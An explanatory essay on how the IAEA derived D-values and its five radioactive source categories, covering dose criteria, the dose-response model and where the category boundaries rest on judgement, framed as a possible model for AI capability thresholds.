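# The IAEA's radioactive source categories and D-values, and whether AI thresholds could be derived the same way

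## Radioactive sources and why they needed ranking

A radioactive source is radioactive material kept for the radiation it gives off. Hospitals aim sources at tumours, manufacturers sterilise medical supplies with them, and oil companies lower them into boreholes to learn about the rock. The strongest could kill a person who spent a few minutes near them without shielding, while the weakest hold far too little material to cause such harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that writes safety standards for nuclear and radiation work, sorts sources into five categories to help governments match their controls to the danger.

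The IAEA's categories depend on one number for each radioactive substance, the D-value. This is the activity (roughly, the amount of radioactivity) at or above which an uncontrolled source could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that lowers their quality of life. The IAEA calculates D-values from stated accident scenarios and stated doses, so a reader can trace how a property of the source leads to an injury and dispute any step. Developers and lawmakers now also set thresholds for AI systems, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards begin. Whether anyone could derive those thresholds the same way depends on how the radiation method works and how much of it rests on judgement.

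### Radiation, dose and injury

Cobalt-60, caesium-137 and tritium (hydrogen-3) are radionuclides, kinds of atom with an unstable nucleus that eventually decays and emits radiation. The activity of a source is the number of decays per second, measured in becquerels (Bq). One becquerel is very small, so source activities are usually given in gigabecquerels (GBq, a thousand million decays per second) or terabecquerels (TBq, a million million). An older unit, the curie, equals 37 GBq.

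A source's activity falls with time. A radionuclide's half-life, T, is the time in which half of its nuclei decay, so a source with initial activity A₀ has activity A₀ × 2^(−t/T) after time t. The half-life is 74 days for iridium-192, 5.3 years for cobalt-60, 30 years for caesium-137 and 1,600 years for radium-226. After two years, an iridium-192 source has about a thousandth of its original activity, while a caesium-137 source still has 95%. Most sources therefore become less dangerous as they age. Plutonium-241 is an exception because it decays into americium-241, which is more harmful by some routes of exposure. The IAEA's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) therefore bases its calculations on the most dangerous mixture of parent and decay products that could arise within ten years of manufacture.

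Activity is a property of the source, but the effect on a person depends on the absorbed dose, which is the radiation energy taken up per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (Gy). One gray is one joule per kilogram, enough to warm water by about 1/4,000 of a degree Celsius. But a few grays to the whole body in a short time can kill, because radiation damages the molecules that cells depend on. The dose also depends on distance, so someone twice as far from a small source receives about a quarter of the dose in the same time.

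How far radiation travels determines which parts of the body it can reach. Photons, which include gamma rays, can pass through many metres of air and many centimetres of the body. Neutrons can cross metres of lead, but water or soft tissue stops them effectively. Beta particles, which are fast electrons, can travel several metres through air but only millimetres into tissue. Alpha particles, which are heavier and slower, cannot get past the outer layers of skin. Alpha particles and neutrons deposit their energy densely along their tracks (high linear energy transfer, or LET), whereas beta particles and photons deposit it thinly (low LET). The same absorbed dose can do different amounts of damage depending on the radiation's LET.

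Exposure can be external, from a source outside the body, or internal, from material a person has breathed in or swallowed. Alpha emitters are normally hazardous only inside the body, while gamma emitters are hazardous both inside and outside it. Most of the sources discussed here are sealed sources, in which the radioactive material is permanently enclosed in a capsule or tightly bonded in solid form. While the capsule is intact, people nearby face only external exposure. If it breaks or leaks, they can also get the material on their skin, breathe it in or swallow it.

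These classes overlap. Strontium-90 emits beta particles, but it can still be harmful at a distance because energetic beta particles turn part of their energy into penetrating photons when they strike heavy material. The IAEA had to count those photons in its calculation for an intact source.

Radiation injures people in two ways. Deterministic effects, such as radiation burns and acute radiation sickness, occur only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises. Stochastic effects, such as leukaemia and thyroid cancer, generally have no threshold, and a higher dose makes them more likely but no more severe. D-values concern only severe deterministic effects, meaning those that are fatal or life-threatening or that permanently reduce quality of life.

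### What people use sources for

Until the 1950s, the only radionuclides generally available were natural ones, especially radium-226. Nuclear reactors and accelerators then made cobalt-60, strontium-90, caesium-137 and iridium-192 widely available, and uses multiplied. The IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003) lists maximum, minimum and typical source activities for dozens of these uses, and the typical values vary widely.

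| Use | Radionuclide | Typical activity (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiator that sterilises food or medical supplies | Cobalt-60 | 150,000 |
| Thermoelectric generator (turns decay heat into electricity) | Strontium-90 | 740 |
| Teletherapy (a beam aimed at a tumour from outside the body) | Cobalt-60 | 150 |
| Industrial radiography (images of welds and castings) | Iridium-192 | 3.7 |
| Well logging (measurements down a borehole) | Americium-241 with beryllium | 0.74 |
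| Gauge for the level of material in a tank | Caesium-137 | 0.19 |
| Low dose rate brachytherapy (a source placed in or beside a tumour) | Caesium-137 | 0.019 |
| Portable soil moisture gauge | Americium-241 with beryllium | 0.0019 |
| Electron capture detector (chemical analysis) | Nickel-63 | 0.00037 |
| Lightning preventer | Radium-226 | 0.0000011 |

The largest irradiator in the inventory has an activity of 560,000 TBq, about two trillion times that of the smallest radium lightning preventer, at 0.00000026 TBq.

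A source's size gives little warning of its danger. An industrial radiography source is less than a centimetre across and a few centimetres long. Operators move it from site to site and use an attached cable to push it out of its heavy shield and pull it back. A passer-by who found one outside its shield would see what the IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000) calls "a small, shiny metallic object" that might be worth something. Labels do not solve the problem, because grime covers them on factory gauges, and some accidents happened even though the device carried the standard trefoil symbol, which the public does not generally recognise as a warning.

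### Why activity alone ranks sources badly

Activity alone is a poor basis for ranking sources, even though every supplier states it, because some radionuclides are far more dangerous than others at the same activity. The D-value is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 2,000 TBq for tritium, so by this measure cobalt-60 is more than 60,000 times as dangerous as the same activity of tritium.

Every cobalt-60 decay emits two energetic gamma rays, which reach deep organs from across a room. Tritium emits only a very weak beta particle that cannot get through the dead outer layer of the skin. The IAEA therefore set no limit on the amount of intact tritium in its 2006 tables, and the figure of 2,000 TBq applies to tritium that has escaped and entered someone's body.

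In the 2003 inventory, a typical cobalt-60 level gauge contains 0.19 TBq, and a typical tritium target, a component for producing neutrons, contains 0.26 TBq. The target has slightly higher activity, but it holds little more than a ten-thousandth of the dangerous amount, or D-value, of tritium, while the gauge holds about six times the D-value of cobalt-60. A regulator who set a single limit of 1 TBq would allow a cobalt-60 source just under the limit, at about thirty times its D-value, and stop a tritium source just over it, at about one two-thousandth of its D-value.

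Tritium is an extreme case, but gamma emitters also differ from one another. In 2000 the IAEA compared four sources of 37 GBq each in contact with the body. The dose rate was about 5 Gy per minute for caesium-137, 8 for iridium-192, 13 for radium-226 and 20 for cobalt-60. At those rates the cobalt source would redden skin in about 12 seconds and the caesium source in about 35.

Multiplying each activity by a fixed factor for the "strength" of its radiation also would not work, because the order of danger can reverse with the circumstances. If a source stays intact, the dangerous amount is 8 TBq for americium-241, which emits mainly alpha particles, and 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, so cobalt is more than 200 times as dangerous per unit of activity. If the material disperses and people take it in, the dangerous amounts are 0.06 TBq for americium and 30 TBq for cobalt, so americium is 500 times as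 dangerous. Any single ranking therefore has to assume scenarios for what will happen to the source.

Some of the danger from a radioactive source depends on how it is built, used and disposed of. A source that leaves its shield during normal work is riskier than one that never does. Small portable devices are easier to steal or lose than a machine bolted into a hospital room. Where disposal is expensive or unavailable, owners tend to store a disused source, but oversight lapses and the source may end up as scrap. A ranking by D-value cannot account for these factors, though the IAEA's first attempt at a ranking gave them at least as much weight as the radiation.

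### From three categories to the D-value

Regulation had lagged behind the spread of sources for decades. The IAEA later described physical protection in the radium era as weak and inventories as irregular and incomplete. It dates its assistance programme to a severe accident in 1987. By the late 1990s, much of the concern was about "orphan" sources, which had never been under regulatory control or had since been lost, stolen or abandoned.

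An international conference in Dijon, France, discussed these worries in September 1998. Later that month the IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, urged governments to set up effective national control systems and asked the agency's staff what more could be done internationally. This led to an Action Plan, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in September 1999. The plan covered seven areas of work, and the agency gave high priority to categorising sources because other parts of the plan could not proceed without it. Governments must know which sources matter most before they can track down lost ones or decide which users need a full licence.

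The first scheme appeared in December 2000 as technical document TECDOC-1191. Its drafters began with the record of accidents. Iridium-192 had caused the most accidents with deterministic injuries, followed by cobalt-60. Industrial radiography accounted for more accidents than teletherapy, but teletherapy for a larger share of the deaths, since its sources are stronger and had exposed more people. From cases such as the one at Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 the drafters distilled three typical situations: someone puts a source in a pocket, an unshielded source irradiates several people in a room, or a capsule ruptures. They then considered each use of sources under five headings (radiological properties, form of the material, conditions of use, exposure scenarios, and what happens at the end of the source's life) and placed it in one of three categories:

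- Category 1: industrial radiography, teletherapy and irradiators.
- Category 2: high and low dose rate brachytherapy, well logging, and fixed industrial gauges with high activity sources.
- Category 3: fixed industrial gauges with lower activity sources.

The drafters ranked practices by using their judgement, rather than a formula, to weigh the headings against one another. Another group of experts could have produced a different list from the same facts. The categories were also very broad. By the document's own figures, Category 1 ranged from radiography sources of 0.1 TBq to irradiators of 400,000 TBq, and the scheme did not rank practices within a category. Category 2 included both permanent palladium-103 implants, with a listed dose rate of zero at one metre, and high dose rate cobalt-60 sources.

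A revised Action Plan in 2001 called for a review of how the scheme was working, and the agency's staff found several limitations, particularly its narrow scope. In July 2003 they replaced it with TECDOC-1344, which introduced the five categories and a calculation that divides a source's activity by a reference activity for its radionuclide. Regulators could now categorize a device that wasn't on any list, which the IAEA expected to be especially useful for new technologies.

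The drafters first considered using the reference activities in the IAEA's transport regulations, known as A1 and A2 values. They rejected them because the values included artificial cut-offs for beta emitters that made sense only for packages in transit. The agency's emergency planners had already worked out D-values to define a "dangerous source", one that calls for emergency arrangements. D-values were based on deterministic injury, as the new categories were to be, so the drafters adopted them.

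The scheme then gained authority quickly. The agency's Code of Conduct on the safety and security of sources adopted its top three categories in 2004, and in August 2005 the whole system became a Safety Guide, RS-G-1.9, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*. A Safety Guide ranks above a technical document because it goes through the agency's standards committees, member states comment on the draft, and its recommendations represent an international consensus on good practice.

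The IAEA published the full derivation of the D-values last. In 2003, an appendix to TECDOC-1344 outlined the scenarios and doses but referred readers to a document listed as "in preparation" for the details. It also warned readers not to work backwards from a D-value to a dose, because the table did not show which dose criterion lay behind each entry. The same table gives 20 TBq both as the D-value of thallium-204 and as ten times that D-value. Readers can spot this error because the second column should be ten times the first, but without the calculation, nobody outside the agency could have caught an error in a D-value itself.

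That calculation appeared in August 2006, in the emergency-preparedness publication EPR-D-VALUES. The IAEA acknowledged there that its emergency-planning documents, which gave D-values for about 65 radionuclides, had not fully described the basis for those values. The original calculation, which it called the expert approach, had drawn on existing guidance and professional judgement to meet a pressing need. EPR-D-VALUES set out that approach in full, added a second calculation from a dose-response model (the risk approach), and extended the list to several hundred radionuclides. The two methods agreed well enough that the IAEA left the earlier values unchanged.

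Outsiders could not check the D-values properly until the values had been in an international standard for a year and in the category scheme for three. The later agreement between the two methods supports the D-values, though the check was not wholly independent. V. Kutkov of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow developed the risk approach, but T. McKenna, the IAEA officer responsible for the 2006 publication, had also been one of the three people responsible for the 2003 scheme, and B. Dodd, another of the three, reviewed the 2006 publication.

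## Which injuries count as severe harm

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the definition of a severe deterministic effect in March 2002 as part of the agency's safety requirements for emergencies. The definition leaves many questions open, such as whether a cataract permanently reduces quality of life and how many exposed people must be hurt before a dose counts as harmful. To derive a D-value from it, the IAEA had to choose a list of injuries and then a dose for each.

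### The injuries on the list

People who die of radiation exposure ultimately die because several organs fail. The IAEA identified the organs it considers critical, reasoning that a person should survive if the dose to each one stays below that organ's threshold. When the source is outside the body, the critical organ is the red bone marrow, which makes blood cells. If someone breathes in or swallows radioactive material, the critical organ may be the marrow or the colon, depending on the radionuclide and its physical form. Inhaled material can also inflame the lungs (pneumonitis), which can be fatal, or scar them (fibrosis). The IAEA says scarring reduces quality of life, but assumed in its calculations that it would eventually be fatal.

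Skin damage worsens in stages as the dose rises, from reddening (erythema) to hair loss, dry peeling, moist peeling (moist desquamation), ulcers and dead tissue. The IAEA counts moist peeling and everything beyond it as severe. It considers this damage potentially fatal when it covers more than 100 cm², especially in combination with other injuries, as happened to firefighters at Chernobyl.

Erythema, or reddening of the skin, does not count because by itself it neither threatens life nor leaves a permanent injury. Under existing international standards, authorities were supposed to act if someone's skin was about to receive 3 Gy within two days. Because that figure was for erythema, the IAEA's experts set it aside and used 25 Gy for severe skin damage, about eight times as much.

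The other injuries on the list usually leave the person alive:

- Necrosis (tissue death) under the skin is the most common severe injury from lost or stolen sources, typically because someone carried one in a hand or pocket. The IAEA counts dead tissue over 50 to 100 cm² and to a depth of 0.5 cm, because surgeons have had to operate repeatedly on such wounds. In the hand, a depth of 0.1 to 0.2 cm is enough, since the person can lose the use of it.
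- Thyroid failure (hypothyroidism) is rarely fatal with proper treatment, but it counts because patients often need hormone drugs for the rest of their lives.
- Cataracts count because they can impair vision or cause blindness.
- Permanent sterility in either sex counts because it would "in many cases" reduce quality of life. Temporary sterility does not.

The bar for a permanent loss of quality of life is fairly low, since needing a lifelong prescription meets it. A source can be "dangerous" in the IAEA's sense without being likely to kill.

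### Two ways to choose the dose

The expert approach uses what the IAEA calls reference levels, which are doses that specialists judged to be just below the true threshold for an injury. Where they could, the specialists started from action levels in existing safety standards, such as 1 Gy to the whole body within two days.

The risk approach instead uses threshold levels. A threshold level is the dose at which the injury would be expected in 5% of the people exposed.

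The risk approach also accounts for differences between kinds of radiation by multiplying the absorbed dose by a factor called relative biological effectiveness, which gives a result in gray-equivalents (Gy-Eq). One gray from alpha particles counts as 7 Gy-Eq in the lung and 2 Gy-Eq in the marrow, while one gray from gamma rays normally counts as 1 Gy-Eq.

| Injury and exposure | Reference level (expert approach) | Threshold level (risk approach) |
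|---|---|---|
| Necrosis of soft tissue beside a source | 25 Gy | 25 Gy-Eq |
| Any severe effect from whole-body exposure to a distant source | 1 Gy | 1 Gy-Eq |
| Moist desquamation from contaminated skin | 25 Gy at a depth of 0.07 mm | 10 Gy-Eq at a depth of 0.4 mm |
| Marrow failure after an intake | 1 Gy in 2 days | 0.2 or 2 Gy-Eq in 30 days, depending on the element |
| Pneumonitis after inhalation | 6 Gy in 2 days for most beta and gamma emitters | 30 Gy-Eq in 30 days |
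| Gut damage after an intake | Not set | 20 Gy-Eq in 30 days |
| Thyroid failure after an intake | 5 Gy | 2 Gy-Eq |

The first two rows matter most for a sealed source that stays intact. The IAEA applies the 25 Gy criterion to someone who carries the source in a pocket for 10 hours (the pocket scenario) and the 1 Gy criterion to someone who stays one metre from it for 100 hours (the room scenario). The 1 Gy criterion is for the dose to the "torso", the IAEA's shorthand for the marrow, lungs, small intestine, thyroid, reproductive organs and lens of the eye, which a distant source irradiates together.

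The two approaches use the same values in both rows. For an intact gamma source, they also use the same exposure times and conversion from activity to dose, so they must produce the same D1-value, the activity at which an intact source becomes dangerous. Their agreement is therefore informative only where the methods differ, which is mainly for dispersed material.

The IAEA treated intakes differently because material inside the body delivers its dose gradually, at a rate that depends on the radionuclide. The intake that would injure 5% of people varies by eight orders of magnitude across the IAEA's list, so no single intake could serve as a threshold. The IAEA therefore looked for a period over which that intake would deliver roughly the same total dose for every radionuclide.

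The IAEA published the comparison for the lung in *Development of an extended framework for emergency response criteria* (2005), an interim report sponsored jointly with the World Health Organization. For five radionuclides with half-lives from under three days to 24,000 years, the total dose at the 5% intake ranged from 60 to 1,300 Gy-Eq over 50 years, but only from 30 to 100 Gy-Eq over 30 days. The IAEA chose the 30-day period and the lowest dose in that range, so the lung threshold may be up to about three times stricter than necessary for some radionuclides.

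### The dose-response model

The 5% criterion needs a formula that links dose to the chance of injury. The IAEA used one that B. Scott first proposed in 1980, with a mathematical form similar to the functions engineers use for the reliability of equipment. The chance R that a person develops a given injury is

R = 1 − exp(−H)

where H is the hazard function. It depends on the dose rate r(t) in the organ throughout the exposure:

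H = ln 2 × [∫ r(t) / (θ∞ + θ₁/r(t)) dt]^V

If the dose rate r is constant, this reduces to

H = ln 2 × (dose / AD₅₀)^V, with AD₅₀ = θ∞ + θ₁/r

AD₅₀ is the dose that injures half of the people exposed. When the dose equals AD₅₀, the bracket is 1, H is ln 2 and R is exactly one half. Each organ and injury has its own three parameters:

- θ∞ is the dose that injures half of the people exposed when it arrives very quickly. For marrow failure it is 4.5 Gy-Eq.
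- θ₁ describes how well the tissue repairs itself during the exposure. Dividing it by the dose rate gives the extra dose that people can tolerate because the exposure is slow. For marrow it is 0.1 (Gy-Eq)² per hour.
- V sets how steeply the risk climbs with dose, which reflects how much people differ in their sensitivity. For marrow it is 6.

The dose that injures 5% of people follows from setting R to 0.05. H is then about 0.051, which is 7.4% of ln 2, and the natural logarithm of 0.074 is −2.6. This gives

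AD₀₅ = (θ∞ + θ₁/r) × exp(−2.6/V)

For a very brief exposure the repair term disappears, and the dose that carries a 5% risk of marrow failure is 4.5 × exp(−2.6/6), or about 2.9 Gy. The same formula gives a 95% risk at about 5.7 Gy, so roughly doubling the dose raises the risk from 5% to 95%.

A slow exposure gives a very different result. At 10 mGy per hour, the rate that the IAEA treats as a reasonable lower bound for danger from a source in a room, the repair term is 0.1/0.01 = 10 Gy. The 5% dose becomes

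(4.5 + 10) × exp(−2.6/6) ≈ 9.4 Gy

A person would need about 39 days of continuous exposure to receive that much.

These marrow figures apply to patients who receive supportive medical care, and the lethal dose is lower without it. With only minimal treatment, θ∞ falls to 3 Gy-Eq and θ₁ to 0.07, and the 5% dose at 10 mGy per hour falls to about 6.5 Gy.

Soft tissue is a special case because the IAEA did not model repair or differences between people for necrosis, and set V to infinity. The formula then becomes a step function at 25 Gy, with nobody injured below that dose and everybody injured above it. The 5% criterion therefore makes no difference for a source in a pocket.

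The parameters come from animal experiments and from analyses of people exposed in accidents and war. The human evidence on the effect of dose rate includes a Mexican family of five who unknowingly lived with a cobalt-60 source in their home. Four of them died. It also includes 23 Japanese fishermen exposed to radioactive fallout. Seven received an estimated 4 Gy or more, and none died of marrow failure.

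Data from groups this small cannot give precise estimates of three parameters. The IAEA stated in 2005 that it used central estimates, did not account for the model's uncertainty, and had too little data to produce separate models for children. A 5% dose from this formula is a best estimate for an average adult, and its decimal places are not very reliable.

### Why the whole-body criterion is 1 Gy

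If marrow failure were the only concern, 1 Gy over 100 hours would be a very cautious criterion. For a 100-hour exposure, the same formula gives a 5% dose of about 4.4 Gy with supportive care, or 3.3 Gy with minimal treatment. Using these doses as the criterion would make the D1-values that depend on the room scenario three or four times higher.

The IAEA used 1 Gy because it wanted one figure to cover every organ in the torso. It describes 1 Gy as the lower bound of the thresholds for the marrow, thyroid, lens and reproductive organs, and cites a table that appears to be the one in its 2005 framework. The table below compares the 5% doses listed in that framework with the formula's results for a brief exposure.

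| Injury | θ∞ (Gy-Eq) | V | 5% dose from the formula (Gy-Eq) | 5% dose listed (Gy-Eq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 3.1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Long-term loss of sperm production | 2.5 | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Permanent loss of ovulation | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thyroid failure | Not given | Not given | – | 2 |
| Marrow failure | 4.5 | 6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Pneumonitis | 10 | 12 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Gut damage | 15 | 10 | 11.6 | 12 |

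The value for cataract is 0.8 Gy, so 1 Gy is not strictly the lower bound. The IAEA seems to have rounded up. On its own curve, a brief dose of 1 Gy would give about 7% of people a cataract, slightly above the 5% it was aiming for. The entry for the testes is also odd, since the listed parameters give 1.9 Gy-Eq rather than 1. Neither discrepancy would change the criterion by much.

Cataract and sterility have the lowest thresholds in the table, so they set the limit. The IAEA had no estimate of θ₁ for either, so the model does not raise their thresholds when exposure is slow. A person who spends 100 hours near an intact source at its D1-value is at much greater risk of eye damage or sterility than of death. However, somewhat stronger sources have killed people. The weakest known to have done so in a room produced between 20 and 50 mGy per hour at one metre, two to five times the dose rate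 on which the criterion is based.

### Injury before birth

The IAEA left foetal injuries off the list even though they fit the definition. Radiation can cause malformations and impair mental development. Most of these effects have thresholds above 100 to 200 mGy, but a dose of 100 mGy between weeks 8 and 25 after conception may measurably reduce the child's IQ. Counting these injuries would have made D1-values about ten times lower.

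The IAEA made the exclusion because it expected that a radiation emergency would very rarely involve a woman in the most sensitive period of pregnancy, and because it thought the lower values would be far too conservative for almost every other case. A tenfold reduction would lower the D-value of caesium-137 from 0.1 TBq to 0.01 TBq. A typical caesium source for low dose rate brachytherapy, at 0.019 TBq, would then count as dangerous.

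The rarity of an injury does not make it less severe, though it is a reasonable argument about how regulators should spend their effort. In 2005 the IAEA quoted an estimate from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends dose limits, that a foetal dose of 1 Gy in weeks 8 to 15 carries roughly a 40% probability of a significant fall in IQ and resulting mental retardation. If a pregnant woman were exposed to the full whole-body criterion, her foetus could receive about that dose. The IAEA's list also leaves out foetal death, although its reasoning mentions only non-fatal injuries. The 2005 thresholds for foetal death are 0.3 Gy-Eq in the first 18 days of pregnancy and 0.6 Gy-Eq from then until day 150, both below the 1 Gy criterion.

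The IAEA did include the foetus in its 2005 criteria for responding to an emergency, at a level of 0.1 Gy-Eq. The difference makes practical sense because responders can ask whether a particular woman is pregnant and arrange care for her, while a D-value applies to every source of a given kind for as long as it exists. Still, "dangerous" in the D-value system reflects a judgement about whom the controls should be designed to protect, and pregnant women receive less protection than other adults.

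### Realistic or cautious assumptions

The decision about the foetus fits the IAEA's wider aim of basing D-values on realistic estimates of risk. The IAEA was concerned that very conservative estimates could lead to unjustified actions, waste resources and give officials and the public a false picture of the danger. It accepted that amounts below the D-value could still injure someone who deliberately swallowed the material or exposed themselves to it.

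The IAEA had seen excessive caution cause harm in emergencies. In 2005 it reported a widespread view that conservative assumptions after Chernobyl had led to actions that did more harm than good. At Goiânia, officials under political and time pressure set very low limits for decontamination and temporary relocation, supposedly to calm the public. As a result, workers disposed of large amounts of personal property, and people came to believe the danger was greater than it was. The IAEA's advisers had already concluded in November 2001 that international guidance should use realistic assumptions and document the basis for them.

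This evidence is mostly testimony from radiation specialists, and it concerns emergencies, in which an unnecessary measure can make a family lose its home. A D-value that is too low causes different problems. Owners of fairly harmless sources must deal with more licensing and security, and regulators have less time for dangerous sources. We cannot judge from Chernobyl and Goiânia how large these problems are.

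Some of the IAEA's assumptions were cautious rather than realistic. It used the lowest threshold of any organ for the whole body. The expert approach also calculates skin dose at a depth of 0.07 mm, although lasting damage arises mainly deeper, and the IAEA acknowledges that this choice is conservative. However, it consistently avoided adding a large safety factor for an unusually vulnerable victim.

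### The lens of the eye after 2011

Cataract has the lowest threshold in the IAEA's table, so new evidence about the eye bears directly on the 1 Gy criterion. In April 2011 the ICRP lowered its threshold for cataract to 0.5 Gy. The previous thresholds for cataracts that impair vision were 5 Gy for a single exposure and more than 8 Gy for a dose split into many parts, according to the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA, 2013). At first sight, the new threshold suggests that the IAEA's criterion is twice as high as it should be.

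However, the ICRP defines a threshold as the dose at which 1% of people develop the effect, while the IAEA defines it as the dose at which 5% do. On the IAEA's cataract curve, the 1% dose is about 0.37 Gy, which is below the ICRP's new figure of 0.5 Gy. If the ICRP's curve has the same shape, its 5% dose would be about 1.1 Gy. The IAEA's 2005 model was therefore stricter than the ICRP's 2011 threshold, so the revision by itself does not undermine the 1 Gy criterion.

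That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. The IAEA's value of V for cataract is 2, so risk rises slowly with dose. If V were 3, the ICRP's figure would imply a 5% dose of about 0.86 Gy. The 5% dose would be below 1 Gy for any V above roughly 2.3, but it could not fall below 0.5 Gy, however steep the curve. By the ICRP's figure, the criterion is therefore at most twice as high as it should be, and correcting it would lower the D1-value of cobalt-60 from 0.03 TBq to no less than about 0.015 TBq.

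The ICRP applies its 0.5 Gy threshold for cataract at any dose rate, so a slow exposure gives no extra margin. The ICRP also assumed that minor clouding of the lens progresses to a cataract that impairs vision, and the threshold would be too strict if it often doesn't. Researchers have since reported higher cataract risks below 0.5 Gy in several groups, including people exposed over long periods, although evidence on cataracts serious enough for surgery is limited. If those findings hold for cataracts that impair vision, the IAEA would have to lower the 1 Gy criterion or stop counting cataract as a severe injury.

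## The A/D ratio and the five categories

The IAEA uses its dose criteria to calculate two dangerous activity levels for each radionuclide, one for an intact source (the D1-value) and one for dispersed material (the D2-value). The lower of the two is the D-value. A regulator then divides a source's activity, A, by its radionuclide's D-value, D, to get the A/D ratio. A typical iridium-192 source for industrial radiography has an activity of 3.7 TBq, and the D-value of iridium-192 is 0.08 TBq, so its A/D ratio is about 46.

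In the 2003 inventory, the ratio ranges from about 0.00000014 for the weakest iron-55 analyser to 19 million for the largest cobalt-60 irradiator. The IAEA divides this range at four points into five categories and describes the danger of each in plain language for the public.

| Category | A/D ratio | Danger from an unshielded source | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Likely to injure permanently anyone who handles it for more than a few minutes. Probably fatal to someone close to it for a few minutes to an hour. | Irradiators, teletherapy, thermoelectric generators |
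| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Could injure permanently within minutes to hours of handling. Could possibly kill someone close to it for hours to days. | Industrial radiography, high and medium dose rate brachytherapy |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Could injure permanently after some hours of handling. Could possibly kill someone close to it for days to weeks, but this is unlikely. | Well logging, fixed gauges with high activity sources |
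| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Very unlikely to injure anyone permanently. Could possibly cause a temporary injury after many hours of handling or many weeks nearby. | Most low dose rate brachytherapy, portable gauges, bone densitometers |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above the exemption level | Could not injure anyone permanently. | Permanent implants, X-ray fluorescence analysers, electron capture detectors |

These descriptions leave out delayed effects such as cancer. In 2003 the IAEA called Category 5 sources "not dangerous", but in 2005 it changed this to "most unlikely to be dangerous". Even a Category 5 source could give someone more than the legal dose limit.

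The descriptions work best for gamma emitters, which are dangerous while intact. Americium-241's D-value is for dispersed material. The strongest americium-241 calibration source in the inventory has an activity of 0.74 TBq and a ratio of 12, which puts it in Category 2, but an intact source would need about eleven times this activity to be dangerous. Someone who read only the Category 2 description would worry that handling the source for a few hours could cause permanent injury, rather than about the material being dispersed.

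### How the IAEA chose the boundaries

The line at an A/D ratio of 1 comes from the harm model, because a source at that ratio has an activity equal to its D-value. The IAEA called it a logical place to divide the list. The line depends on every judgement behind the D-value, including the 1 Gy criterion and the decision to leave out injuries to a foetus, but the IAEA added no further judgement in drawing it.

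Two categories were too few for all the IAEA's purposes, which ranged from licensing to searching for lost sources. It set the next boundary at an A/D ratio of 10 because a source at that level could deliver a life-threatening dose "in a relatively short period of time". It did not define a short period, but the dose-response model for marrow failure gives a rough idea of what this means.

If a gamma source's D-value comes from the room scenario, a source with a ratio of 1 delivers 10 mGy per hour at one metre, and the dose rate rises in proportion to the ratio. With the IAEA's parameters for people who receive supportive medical care, the marrow formula gives these exposure times:

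| A/D ratio | Dose rate at one metre | Time to a 5% risk of death | Time to a 50% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 Gy per hour | 39 days | 60 days |
| 10 | 0.1 Gy per hour | 36 hours | 55 hours |
| 100 | 1 Gy per hour | 3 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 Gy per hour | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |

These times fit the plain-language descriptions well and give some support to the line at 10. Between ratios of 1 and 10, the time to a 50% risk of death falls by a factor of 26, because the marrow has much less time to repair itself. Beyond 10, repair makes little difference, and each tenfold increase in activity shortens the time by a factor of only 10 to 12. The IAEA did not use this argument, and the change is gradual enough that a line at 5 or 20 would be about as easy to defend.

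The IAEA drew a line at 1,000 because some very strong sources, such as thermoelectric generators, would otherwise have shared a category with much weaker ones, such as those for high dose rate brachytherapy. The figure does not follow from the model. The IAEA relied on operational experience, professional judgement and lessons from accidents to separate the two groups.

But the line at 1,000 does not do this very well. The typical ratio in the 2003 inventory is 740 for a strontium-90 generator and 170 for a plutonium-238 generator, so both fall below the line, along with the brachytherapy sources. They are in Category 1 only because the IAEA assigned all such generators to it, whatever their ratio. A line at 100 would have worked better at typical activities, because every combination of use and radionuclide that the IAEA assigned to Category 1 has a typical ratio above 100, and every one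 it assigned to Category 2 has a typical ratio below 100.

One possible defence of 1,000 is that it reserves the top category for sources that can kill within an hour. The IAEA does not make this argument in its rationale or explain there why it preferred 1,000 to 100.

A wide range of uses remained below an A/D ratio of 1, so the IAEA also drew a line at 0.01, using experience and judgement rather than an injury calculation. At that line, the D-value is only a common unit for sources too weak to cause severe injuries. The lower limit for Category 5 is the exemption level for each radionuclide, which comes from a separate list in the international Basic Safety Standards.

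The IAEA did not use a formula to choose the number of categories either. It feared that countries would split a shorter list in their own ways, and that a longer one would imply unwarranted precision and discourage people from using it. It therefore tells regulators not to subdivide the categories, although in 2003 it said they could combine them. As a result, Category 1 includes both a typical caesium-137 blood irradiator, with a ratio of 2,600, and a typical cobalt-60 sterilisation plant, with a ratio of 4.9 million. The ratios in Category 3 span only a factor of ten.

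The IAEA acknowledges in the Safety Guide that the boundaries rest largely on "international consensus judgements". The boundary at 1 is based on an injury and the boundary at 10 has a partial physical reason, but readers have to take the other two largely on trust.

### Why some uses have a fixed category

Regulators do not always have to calculate the A/D ratio, because the IAEA has already assigned most common uses to a category. In doing so, it considered the nature of the work, how easily the source can be moved, and the record of accidents. It also preferred to keep each use in a single category where possible.

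These assignments often override the ratio. In the 2003 inventory, 68 combinations of use and radionuclide have an assigned category. At typical activities, the ratio alone would put 23 of them in a different category. The IAEA moved 22 of these to a stricter category and one to a less strict one.

| Use and radionuclide | Typical A/D ratio | Category by ratio | Assigned category |
|---|---|---|---|
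| Thermoelectric generator, strontium-90 | 740 | 2 | 1 |
| Teletherapy, caesium-137 | 190 | 2 | 1 |
| High dose rate brachytherapy, iridium-192 | 2.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Industrial radiography, ytterbium-169 | 0.62 | 4 | 2 |
| Industrial radiography, thulium-170 | 0.28 | 4 | 2 |
| Well logging, californium-252 | 0.056 | 4 | 3 |
| Well logging, americium-241 with beryllium | 12 | 2 | 3 |

The thermoelectric generators are in Category 1 because they are likely to be in remote, unsupervised places and may contain large amounts of strontium or plutonium. These facts affect how likely someone is to lose control of the source, which the A/D ratio leaves out.

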